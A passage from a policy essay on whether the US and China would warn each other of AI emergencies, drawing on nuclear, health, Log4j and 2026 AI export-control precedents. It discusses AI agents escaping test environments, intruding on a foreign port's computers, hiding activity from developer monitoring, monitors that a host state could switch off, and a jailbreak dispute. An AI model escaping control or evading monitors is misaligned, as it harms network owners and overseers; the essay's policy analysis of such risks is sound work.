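| SB 53 | Probably not | Evidence that the agent deceived its developer |
| OECD | A hazard, not an incident | Discovery of actual harm |
| Wei and Heim | Yes, as a near miss | Proof that it could not have caused harm |
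| Elmgren and Koh | No | Danger that requires an urgent, large-scale response |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalation or alert | Whether the agent "evaded" control |
| US-China incident channel | Unknown | A published definition |

Some of these answers depend on details that might take weeks to establish. SB 53 would probably not apply if the test environment was badly configured and the agent simply used an open connection, but it might apply if the agent had hidden its activity from the developer's monitoring. Under the framework of Gomez and colleagues, a cautious official would escalate at once on the grounds that the agent had evaded control, while another might send only an alert on the grounds that the developer could have stopped it at any moment.

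The four health questions would not give a clear answer either. An official might decide that the escape had no serious effect, but would still have to decide whether it was unusual. Haustein and colleagues found that some officials considered a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic unexpected, while others did not, presumably because resistance had been rising for years. Similarly, an AI agent's escape would have looked extraordinary in January 2026, but by October, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, an official could plausibly call it routine.

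A government that preferred not to report could use these gaps. It could adopt a definition that requires harm, call the event a software vulnerability, or keep assessing the event for weeks, because nobody has published a deadline for the channel. Each choice would be defensible, so Beijing would struggle to prove bad faith even if it later learned all the facts.

The easiest excuse for not reporting is that there was "no known damage". Only the port can check its computers, so the American government can't find out whether there was damage without telling someone in China what happened. A rule that requires reporting only when harm is known therefore gives a reluctant government a reason not to ask. A company can reach a similar conclusion without intending to deceive. OpenAI may have done so when it judged the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to be below its disclosure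 threshold, though the institute was better placed to know whether the data was public.

### A short always-notify list

The obvious remedy is to copy the first step of Annex 2 and agree on a few events that a government must always report. The immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose are natural candidates. For these events, a government would only have to establish whether one had happened, not judge how serious it was, though a dishonest government could still lie. Junior officials might also get clearance more easily to send a report that the rules plainly require.

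One objection is that such a list could produce too many false alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common harmless events are. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI escapes and similar events a year, five of which are real emergencies. A rule that performed as Annex 2 did in the test by Edelstein and colleagues would catch nearly all five, but it would also flag about 617 of the 995 harmless events (62 percent). Fewer than one in a hundred flagged events would be a real emergency. To match the health result, where about one notification in three was warranted, the rule could flag only about 1 percent of the harmless events.

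The WHO can ask its staff to sort through weak reports, but a rival might put its cyber forces on alert after the first few and then stop paying attention. Services Australia, whose inbox attracted many hoaxes, took almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's real warning. These risks are a good reason to keep the list short and report near misses through a slower exchange.

Near misses are also difficult because a government would have little reason to believe a rival's promise not to exploit the ones it reported. Aviation has collected many near-miss reports partly by keeping accident investigations separate from blame, which Gomez and colleagues consider essential. Wei and Heim similarly found that reporting systems seldom work for both learning from mistakes and punishing them.

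The other objection is that a warning can reveal too much, and the three triggers differ in this respect. A report that a model had given expert-level help with a biological weapon would reveal to the rival how capable the model was, and perhaps that a similar model could do the same. A report of stolen weights would reveal a security failure, and would be very awkward if the rival were the main suspect. Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to theft by third parties, but the victim may not know at first who stole the weights.

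A warning that an agent has reached the other country's computers reveals much less. The recipient already holds some of the evidence, and the sender can say, without describing the model, that the agent is its own and got out by accident. Like a missile launch notice, the warning also protects the sender. If the two governments can agree on only one event for the list, it should probably be an AI agent's unintended connection to computers in the other country that it had no permission to use. The developer in the example could recognise this from its own records, without knowing whether the agent had done any damage.

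Officials would still need judgement to apply that rule. An agent may visit thousands of public websites, so they would have to separate ordinary browsing from an attempt to get past access controls. People can disagree about that distinction, as they did over whether the Medicare portal's data was public. The standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose could start with American and Chinese officials separately classifying the same invented cases and comparing their answers, which wouldn't require either government to reveal a real incident. Haustein and colleagues needed only ten cases to find where health officials disagreed.

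## Would military secrecy stop a warning?

A government reveals little by admitting that a commercial AI agent has accidentally entered a rival's computers. It might reveal much more if the agent belonged to its armed forces or an intelligence agency. The nuclear and health rules treat military events differently, and in both fields some governments have hidden or obscured military accidents.

### Article 3 and the weapon states' promises

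Nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities and activities in Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention, so the convention does not require governments to report accidents with them. Under Article 3, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, states only "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. A state that does so can also leave out details such as the cause, because the treaty's list of required information applies only to accidents under Article 1.

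The five recognised nuclear-weapon states made promises instead of accepting a legal duty. In September 1986, US Energy Secretary John Herrington told an IAEA conference that the United States would voluntarily report any other nuclear accident that might have significant radiological effects across a border. He answered "Yes" when asked whether this included military accidents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US will inform if radiation leaks* (1986). The Soviet Union and Britain had already made similar statements. China (1986) confirmed its promise in a note to the IAEA that November.

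India, Mauritius and Saudi Arabia objected that the treaty did not oblige the weapon states to report accidents with their weapons. India complained of "serious and inherent defects", according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997), a collection of states' declarations. It ratified the treaty anyway, citing "solemn assurances" from the five weapon states that they would notify all accidents. India overstated the American and Chinese promises, which covered only accidents with possible effects abroad.

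It is hard to say how much the promises are worth. In 1996 a British defence minister told Parliament that no accident with a British nuclear weapon had ever required the government to inform another country (Hansard 1996). The minister added that Britain also had bilateral arrangements, whose terms were classified. Britain's partners were presumably friendly, but the arrangements show that governments can agree on how to report military accidents without publishing the details.

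The IHR have no military exemption. They require states to share information about unusual health events "irrespective of origin or source", which would include a leak from a weapons laboratory. But when the United States accepted the rules in 2006, it said it would not consider it practical to report a health risk outside its territory if doing so would undermine its armed forces' ability to operate.

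### Sverdlovsk, 1979

No such duty existed when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, because the old health rules covered only a few named diseases. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that at least 68 people died. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter at an anthrax production facility. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the production of such weapons, so an honest explanation would have exposed a forbidden programme as well as an accident.

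The first report abroad appeared about six months later in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation in the city. The United States had held evidence of the accident for months without recognising it, and the same could easily happen with traces of an AI incident.

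Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and accused Washington of stirring up the arms race. The dispute worsened relations that were already deteriorating after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It was still unsettled in 1989, when Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told a Senate hearing that it supported the Soviet explanation. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain", an accusation that turned out to be unsubstantiated. That probably made Meselson more sceptical of the accusation about Sverdlovsk, which was accurate.

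Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth to President George Bush in February 1992 and spoke about it publicly in May. Meselson led a team to the city that June, and the visit changed his mind. The team's 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site. A senior Russian general still rejected this explanation in 1998.

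Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied about its cause. If they had, even a powerful local official could not have sent an accurate warning. But other countries had little need for a warning, because anthrax rarely spreads between people and the known victims were in or near the city. Sverdlovsk is therefore better evidence of how governments protect a secret programme than of whether they would warn neighbours of a danger that could reach them.

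### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom, and reportedly two military personnel. Rosatom acknowledged the deaths two days later and said the accident involved "isotopic sources of fuel" (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*).

The same day, the two Russian radiation stations nearest the explosion, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors nuclear testing worldwide. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven stations were still transmitting by 13 August. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues".

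The timing was suspicious. The CTBTO's head published a simulation in which the plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, according to The Fiji Times. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that the Russian defence ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. But the station at Bilibino, in Russia's far east and outside the area of the simulation, also went silent. DW reported that it and one other station later came back online. Russian officials may well have cut off the data deliberately, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

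If they did, they were probably hiding the missile's design more than a danger to the public. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, suggested this in remarks quoted by The Moscow Times (2019). Knowing which radioactive substances were in the air could have helped foreign analysts work out what kind of engine had exploded, and the CTBTO shares its data with all the test-ban treaty's signatories, including the United States. Vladimir Putin had already made the missile's existence public in 2018.

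When the IAEA contacted Russia about the explosion, the emergencies ministry replied that the Early Notification Convention did not apply. The weaker of its two reasons was that the site was not a facility for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and makes no exception for military reactors. The United States later concluded that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russian crews were recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. If the missile's engine was a reactor, the accident arguably fell within Article 1's list.

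The ministry also said that radiation in the region was at its natural level. This was a stronger argument, because a state has to notify only if a release could significantly affect another country. Thomas DiNanno, the American official who accused Russia of a cover-up, agreed that the radiation cloud was "not dangerous per se". Russia therefore probably broke neither the treaty nor the Soviet promise of 1986.

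Russia did not keep its secret for long. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, used satellite images and ship-tracking data to identify the likely weapon, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm their conclusion within two weeks of the explosion. But Russia seems to have faced few consequences for its secrecy beyond public criticism. The case also shows a weakness of any monitoring system that depends on equipment in the monitored country. If the United States and China installed AI monitors in each other's data centres, either government could switch off those on its own soil just when they mattered, though the sudden loss of data would attract attention.

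### When openness exposes a state to attack

A government may resist openness even when it has no forbidden programme to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might secretly build weapons and another monitors it. For an agreement to hold, the monitoring must catch violations well enough to deter cheating. It must also reveal so little about the monitored state's forces that the other state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

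Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 60 percent chance of catching it. The monitored state will refuse inspections thorough enough to expose its military bases to attack. If it can safely accept only inspections with up to a 40 percent chance of catching cheating, no agreement is possible. If it can safely accept up to 80 percent, the two states could settle on a level between 60 and 80.

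Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the programmes had been suspended, which contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

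An incident warning requires much less openness than an inspection because it is a single message and the sender chooses the words. But a rival that suspects an attack may not believe an intrusion was accidental without seeing the agent's instructions or the developer's logs, which could also show how the system works. The sender therefore has to provide convincing evidence without revealing details the rival could exploit.

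The model may also overstate the appeal of silence in an AI emergency. The monitoring state in the model can miss a violation but never mistakes innocent behaviour for one. The model therefore omits one reason an innocent government has to explain an AI accident, which is to avoid being wrongly suspected of a violation.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why openness may be harder for AI than for civilian nuclear power. It assesses 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders could tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how far each technology was integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Civilian and military nuclear programmes look alike in their early stages, but they are fairly isolated from other activities. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage but not about exposing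 the rest of the country's defences.

AI's military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and a single model can serve offices, factories and armies. Vaynman and Volpe expect these two features to defeat attempts to limit military AI, but suggest that governments might have more success with rules about behaviour, which they could check by observing its effects. An incident channel fits that suggestion fairly well, since a government can describe an intrusion without opening its models to inspection.

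### Military ties and legal exemptions

American frontier developers already do a good deal of defence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, which gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. The public evidence about Chinese companies is thinner. An American official alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was supporting military and intelligence operations. American officials have an interest in emphasising such links, but the Chinese government openly encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces.

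These ties make even a warning about a commercial model more sensitive. If the Pentagon uses a version of the same model, a description of how an agent escaped might help Chinese hackers attack a military system. Describing what the agent did after escaping could reveal abilities the developer had not announced, such as finding a previously unknown flaw in port software. And if the agent came from a secret project, even acknowledging the agent might reveal that the project existed.

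Several AI rules leave military systems out:

- **The EU AI Act** does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- **The Council of Europe's AI convention**, adopted in 2024, excludes national defence.
- **SB 53**, California's law on frontier developers, gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.
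- **China's 2023 rules on generative AI** cover services offered to the public in China, so a system that the armed forces developed for their own use would fall outside them.

These exemptions don't prevent a government from warning a rival. But they mean a military AI accident may produce no domestic incident report, so the civilian officials who run a channel might never hear of it. Health offices have had a similar problem. Anema and colleagues found that few of the offices they surveyed received surveillance data from national security agencies. Neither the US nor China has said whether their incident channel covers military accidents.

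### Reporting consequences without causes

A government might get round the problem by reporting what happened to the other country without explaining why. For the Chinese port, an American notice might read:

> At 14:20 UTC today, an AI agent under United States control entered computers at your port without permission. We did not intend this. Please block the addresses listed below and cancel any accounts created since then. We will send an update within six hours.

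| Part of the notice | What Beijing would learn | Could Beijing find out for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of entry | When to start searching its records | Yes, if the port keeps good logs |
| "Under United States control" | Which government is responsible | Perhaps, after a long investigation |
| "We did not intend this" | The American explanation | No, and it could not easily check it |
| List of addresses | Some of the computers the agent used | Partly, from network traffic |

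Beijing would also learn that an American agent could get past the port's defences, and roughly how quickly someone in the United States had noticed. It would not learn the name of the model or its developer, the agent's assignment or how it escaped. Port engineers could start containing the agent without those facts. Missile launch notices, such as Russia's before the Dnipro strike, similarly reveal little about how a missile works.

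However, Beijing would soon want to know whether other copies of the agent were loose and whether the same thing could happen again. The American government could answer the first question with a number, but it could hardly answer the second without saying something about the cause. Neighbours of a damaged reactor need to know the cause for a similar reason, and the Early Notification Convention requires the state where the accident happened to give it.

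Leaving out a detail can also reveal something. Suppose the American government sends ten warnings, one of which concerns a secret military project. If it names the developer in the nine civilian cases, the missing name in the tenth reveals the military project. If it also withholds the name in three civilian cases, an unnamed warning has a one in four chance of being the military one. If it never names the developer, the chance is one in ten. The two governments would therefore do better to use the same short form for every first warning, even though civilian warnings would then be less informative.

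The earlier reporting model suggests that a short notice could make a large difference. For an intrusion into a rival's network, a government with *c* at 12, *b* at 4 and *d* at 20 would send a warning if the chance of discovery was above 0.25. Suppose military secrets double *c* to 24. The threshold for a full report rises to 20/44, or 0.45, which is above the 0.40 chance of discovery in the port example, so the government stays silent. If a short notice reduced the harm from disclosure to 10 and still brought the same help, the threshold would fall to 6/44, or 0.14, and the government would send it. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that a short notice would lower the threshold.

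If American intelligence had deliberately placed an AI agent in the port's network and then lost control of it, the government could not truthfully call the entry unintended, and even a short notice would amount to a confession of espionage. The government might try to stop the agent secretly, or leave Beijing to blame criminals. As at Sverdlovsk, admitting the accident would mean admitting the programme behind it. A dangerous failure that stayed inside a military laboratory would be a different problem, because it would have no consequences abroad to report.

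### If frontier projects become more secret

Warnings would probably become rarer if governments moved frontier AI work into classified projects. Fewer employees, contractors and journalists would know about each system, and a rival would find it harder to trace an escaped agent to its source. If the chance of tracing the agent at the port fell from 50 to 10 percent, the overall chance of discovery would fall from 40 to 8 percent. In the model, the American government would then not send even the short notice.

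Secrecy could also keep the news from the people who are supposed to pass it on. Elmgren and Koh propose that civilian agencies run an AI channel, but the agencies' staff might not have clearance to know about a classified project. Someone inside the project would need authority to approve a short warning without explaining the whole programme to the officials sending it.

Greater government control would let officials learn of an accident in a government laboratory without waiting for a company to report it. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. But the Soviet military knew about Sverdlovsk from the start and still concealed it, so learning sooner would help only if officials wanted to warn others.

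A warning is therefore least likely from secret projects whose failures stay within the country or whose agents are hard to trace. It is more likely after an accidental intrusion that the other country would probably notice and blame on the right government. Washington and Beijing could more easily agree on a short form of warning while most frontier models are still commercial products, because either could then use it without revealing that a secret project exists.

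## Would AI developers report when their governments would not?

A government that stays silent about an emergency may not control everyone who knows about it. Doctors, scientists and companies have sometimes passed on news before their governments did, and several suffered for it. An AI developer has better evidence than a hospital doctor and can afford lawyers, but it also has more reason to keep quiet, because the failure would usually be its own.

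### Doctors and scientists who spoke first

In June 2012 a man with severe pneumonia entered a private hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and died there later that month. Hussein (2014), in *The story of the first MERS patient*, credits Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist in the hospital's small laboratory, with discovering the virus responsible, now known as MERS. Zaki sent a sample to the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and in September announced the new virus on ProMED, the bulletin that later carried the first news from Wuhan. Doctors in London were then treating a patient from Qatar for an unexplained illness. Within days of Zaki's post, a British laboratory found almost the same virus in that patient.

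Zaki lost his job and returned to Egypt. According to *Brief Report*, an entry in an online bibliography of medical history, this happened for political reasons immediately after he sent the sample to Rotterdam. Other accounts link the dismissal to the ProMED post. Either way, he had shared the news abroad without waiting for the Saudi health ministry.

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that his hospital had patients with what looked like SARS. He did not try to warn foreigners. Screenshots spread, and on 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. Li died of COVID-19 in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand after a public outcry and an official inquiry.

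Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the coronavirus genome by 5 January 2020 and told the health authorities. They did not give him permission to publish it. On 11 January he let a collaborator in Sydney, Edward Holmes, post it online, which helped laboratories elsewhere develop tests. The South China Morning Post reported that the next day the authorities ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification", without giving specific reasons.

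It is less certain that the closure was a punishment. Holmes said the laboratory was later barred from isolating the virus, but ABC 17 News notes that this restriction may have been separate from the rectification order. Zhang described the order in milder terms in 2020. His troubles continued for years, and in 2024 he staged a sit-in outside his laboratory after his team suddenly had to leave it. The health centre that housed the laboratory said it was renovating, and Zhang wrote that the authorities had "tentatively agreed" to let the team back in, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

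These cases show that individuals can get important news out when a government is slow, sometimes with a single message. But none of the three was admitting a mistake. Zaki and Zhang could also expect scientific credit, which an engineer would not get for reporting that their own company's agent had broken into a port. We also know about these three because they spoke, and nobody can count the colleagues who saw what happened to them and said nothing.

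### What nuclear operators told, and whom

Nuclear plant operators are a closer match for AI developers, because AI developers would also be reporting on themselves. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for the American company General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government to say that the operator TEPCO had hidden damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. In August 2002 TEPCO admitted that it might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases. Its chairman and president resigned, and by the following April it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

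In 2007 TEPCO disclosed that it had also hidden a 1978 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, in which control rods slipped out of place and a nuclear chain reaction went on for hours while the reactor was supposed to be shut down. The Hokuriku Electric Power Company had a similar accident at its Shika plant in 1999 and hid it until 2007. If TEPCO had reported the 1978 accident, Hokuriku's engineers might have known what to guard against.

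Both companies had a confidential way to share such news. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Its members, who include operators in the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, share reports on accidents and near misses and send teams to inspect one another's plants. Only members see the reports, so an operator can describe an embarrassing failure without telling the press or a foreign government. Japan's operators had belonged for about a decade when Hokuriku hid the Shika accident, so membership did not guarantee that operators would report accidents, even to companies from friendly countries.

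WANO is nevertheless the best evidence that companies in rival states can exchange bad news routinely. Its members have unusually good reasons to do so. An accident at one plant can lead governments to close plants everywhere, and a power company in Pakistan does not compete for customers with one in India. AI developers also have reason to worry about each other's accidents, since a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all. But they compete for the same customers, and a competitor might learn what an agent could do from a description of how it escaped.

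The nearest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which several American companies founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. No Chinese developer is known to belong to the Forum, so American companies have no established way to warn Chinese ones through it.

### Alibaba and Log4j

The closest precedent for an AI developer comes from ordinary software. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. The flaw let attackers take over many servers around the world. Chen reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw from a third party 15 days later, on 9 December,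 according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

Reports disagree about whether Alibaba had broken a rule. China had introduced regulations on software flaws that September. Infosecurity Magazine cites a reading under which companies had two days to tell the Chinese authorities. But Israel Defense's *An Alibaba security analyst discovered the Log4j flaw* repeats the South China Morning Post's explanation that companies had to report flaws in their own software and that the rules only encourage them to report flaws in other people's. Alibaba owns the Post, which gives the newspaper an interest in the milder reading. The two readings may describe different duties. Log4j belonged to Apache, but Alibaba presumably used it in its own services,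 so the ministry could have argued that the flaw was also Alibaba's.

The penalty mostly affected Alibaba's standing. The South China Morning Post described membership of the partnership as official recognition of a company's skill in handling threats, and said any business losses were hard to determine. The ministry published no statement about its decision. Alibaba said it had not recognised the flaw's severity at first and promised to manage reporting better.

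Chen had followed normal practice among security researchers, who tell whoever can fix the problem. The ministry's response showed Chinese companies that they also had to tell the government quickly. In July 2022 an American government review of Log4j raised the concern that rules requiring such reports could give Beijing early knowledge of unfixed flaws. A company therefore can't assume that a foreign government will see a prompt domestic report as good conduct.

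China's rules also forbid companies from giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, so Alibaba could lawfully tell Apache. If a Chinese developer found that its agent had exploited an unknown flaw in American port software, it could tell the software's maker but would need to be careful about what it told the port.

Alibaba was reporting someone else's mistake, and its engineer received public credit for finding it. The case is therefore better evidence about the order in which a Chinese company would tell people than about whether it would admit its own failure. After 2021, such a company would probably tell the government first.

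### What companies must report, and to whom

AI companies now face several incident-reporting rules. The rules define reportable incidents differently, and some incidents aren't covered by any of them, but every report they require goes to an authority in the state or region that made the rule.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
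| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York State, which is creating an office for this in its financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
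| China's cybersecurity incident measures | In force since November 2025 | Police and sector authorities, or the provincial internet regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |
| China's rules on software flaws | In force since September 2021 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days for flaws in a company's own products |

China's cybersecurity measures apply to incidents above a certain severity that damage networks or data and harm the state, society or economy. If a Chinese AI agent damaged only an American company's computers, its developer might not have to report anything.

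The deadlines could leave Washington knowing less than Beijing. Suppose an American AI agent disrupts the Chinese port, and the port's staff notice. If the disruption is serious enough, the port has an hour to tell the Chinese authorities. The American developer may notice at the same time but have 15 days to tell California, if SB 53 covers the incident. California may share the report with the federal government but does not have to. Beijing could therefore ask about the agent two weeks before any rule required the developer to tell an American official.

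The EU rules come closest to reporting across borders. An American or Chinese developer that offers its most capable models in Europe must report serious incidents to a foreign authority, the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office could become one of the few bodies that receive reports from both countries' companies. However, it must protect confidential information and is not required to pass warnings on to Washington or Beijing. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the code of practice, which sets the specific deadlines for reporting.

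American developers have no comparable duty to report to China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so the Chinese government has little legal power over them.

### The June export-control order

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

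The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

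Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but unsettled. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It was unclear whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately through an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the government does not publish these letters and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review describes the letter as secret and says Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

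On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the controls had ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and access returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for its current and future models, and report any malicious activity to the US government. The Commerce Department said it could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. They amount to a federal reporting duty for a single company, with a severe penalty and no publicly known deadline.

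This episode gives developers mixed incentives. The government may act on what somebody else reports about their models, which is a reason to report first. But one report of a weakness can also lead to a company's best products being taken off the market within hours, so a manager who finds a similar weakness might fix it quietly. On Sacks's account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by acting on the government's request, which suggests that developers benefit from cooperating. Developers who believe Anthropic's account would draw the opposite conclusion.

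The order also affected people who might need a warning. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it cut off cyber defenders in partner countries along with everyone else. The order also raises the question of whether a developer could tell a Chinese victim which flaw an agent used and how, which the victim may need to know to stop the intrusion. The ordinary American controls on hacking technology exempt information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. But a new letter could impose wider restrictions overnight, and a cautious lawyer would want written permission before the developer sent technical details to China.

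The government did not silence Anthropic, however. The company announced the order the same day, disputed its basis and apologised to its customers. It could hardly have hidden the disappearance of two popular models, and it was complaining about the government's conduct rather than admitting fault of its own. Still, an American company criticised its government in public, which would be far riskier for a Chinese company.

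### The cryptography findings

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had news that the government did want to control. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted closely with it on "what to disclose and when". The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

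The government first addressed the problem publicly on 2 December, in a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, and two other federal offices. They said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The remedy is to move to newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and don't share the weaknesses. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer.

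*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly held off since October, and Google's work had stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement announced no pause and quoted with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

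These findings are useful evidence because they resemble an AI emergency in one respect, which is that a few American companies were the first to know about a danger to other countries. They were not an AI incident, since no model had escaped or attacked anyone. The companies told their own government and apparently kept the secret for months. At least three companies and several agencies knew something of it, so a much earlier leak might have seemed likely, but The Information, a technology news outlet, reported OpenAI's pause only on 30 November, two days before the official announcement.

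The companies had defensible reasons for withholding the details, because the same information could help people repair a system or attack it. But the vagueness caused problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, but complained that everyone else had to rely on hints and guesses about which kinds of encryption were affected. Soghoian feared that this would lead to rushed and disruptive upgrades.

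No public statement mentions a separate warning to Beijing. Chinese companies use much of the same cryptography as everyone else, so they benefited from the public advice to upgrade, but they seem to have received it no earlier than others did. VandeHei writes that one fear among American intelligence officials was that China could steal the research. A government with that fear is unlikely to approve a message to China that is more informative than the public advice.

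According to the Reuters report, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work and a requirement that it see any significant findings first. Non-American cryptographers could then lose access to their own results. If the government applied similar rules to AI accidents, the engineer who best understood an escaped agent might not be allowed to discuss it with foreign victims, or even to keep working on it.

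A right to see significant findings first would resemble what the Chinese ministry wanted from Alibaba. The two governments have different legal systems, but both have good reason to want the first look at a discovery that could help them attack or defend computers. Sam Altman said on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when" in this field. One source said the reported pause had set Anthropic back by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Companies willing to accept such a setback at an agency's request would probably also delay a warning to a foreign government if officials asked them to.

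### Motives for speaking and for silence

A company weighs much the same things as a government, but its own government may also punish it for reporting. In the basic case of the earlier model, reporting left a government 8 worse off and being caught staying silent left it 15 worse off, so it reported if the chance of discovery was above 0.53. Suppose a company faces the same losses, plus a punishment of 4 for reporting against its government's wishes. It would then report only if the chance of discovery was above 12/15, or 0.80. If the punishment were 7 or more, it would never report.

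Government pressure can also reduce the penalty a company faces if its silence is discovered, because the company can say it was following instructions. If the extra penalty for silence fell from 5 to 2, the company would lose 12 in total on discovery, and a punishment of 4 for reporting would be enough to keep it silent even if it was sure the secret would come out. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why a company that would report on its own might stay quiet after a call from an intelligence agency.

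Legal penalties for failing to report vary widely. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which a frontier developer would barely notice. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The risk of lawsuits can encourage or discourage reporting. A victim who was never warned can claim that the delay made the damage worse, but a prompt and detailed admission gives other plaintiffs evidence.

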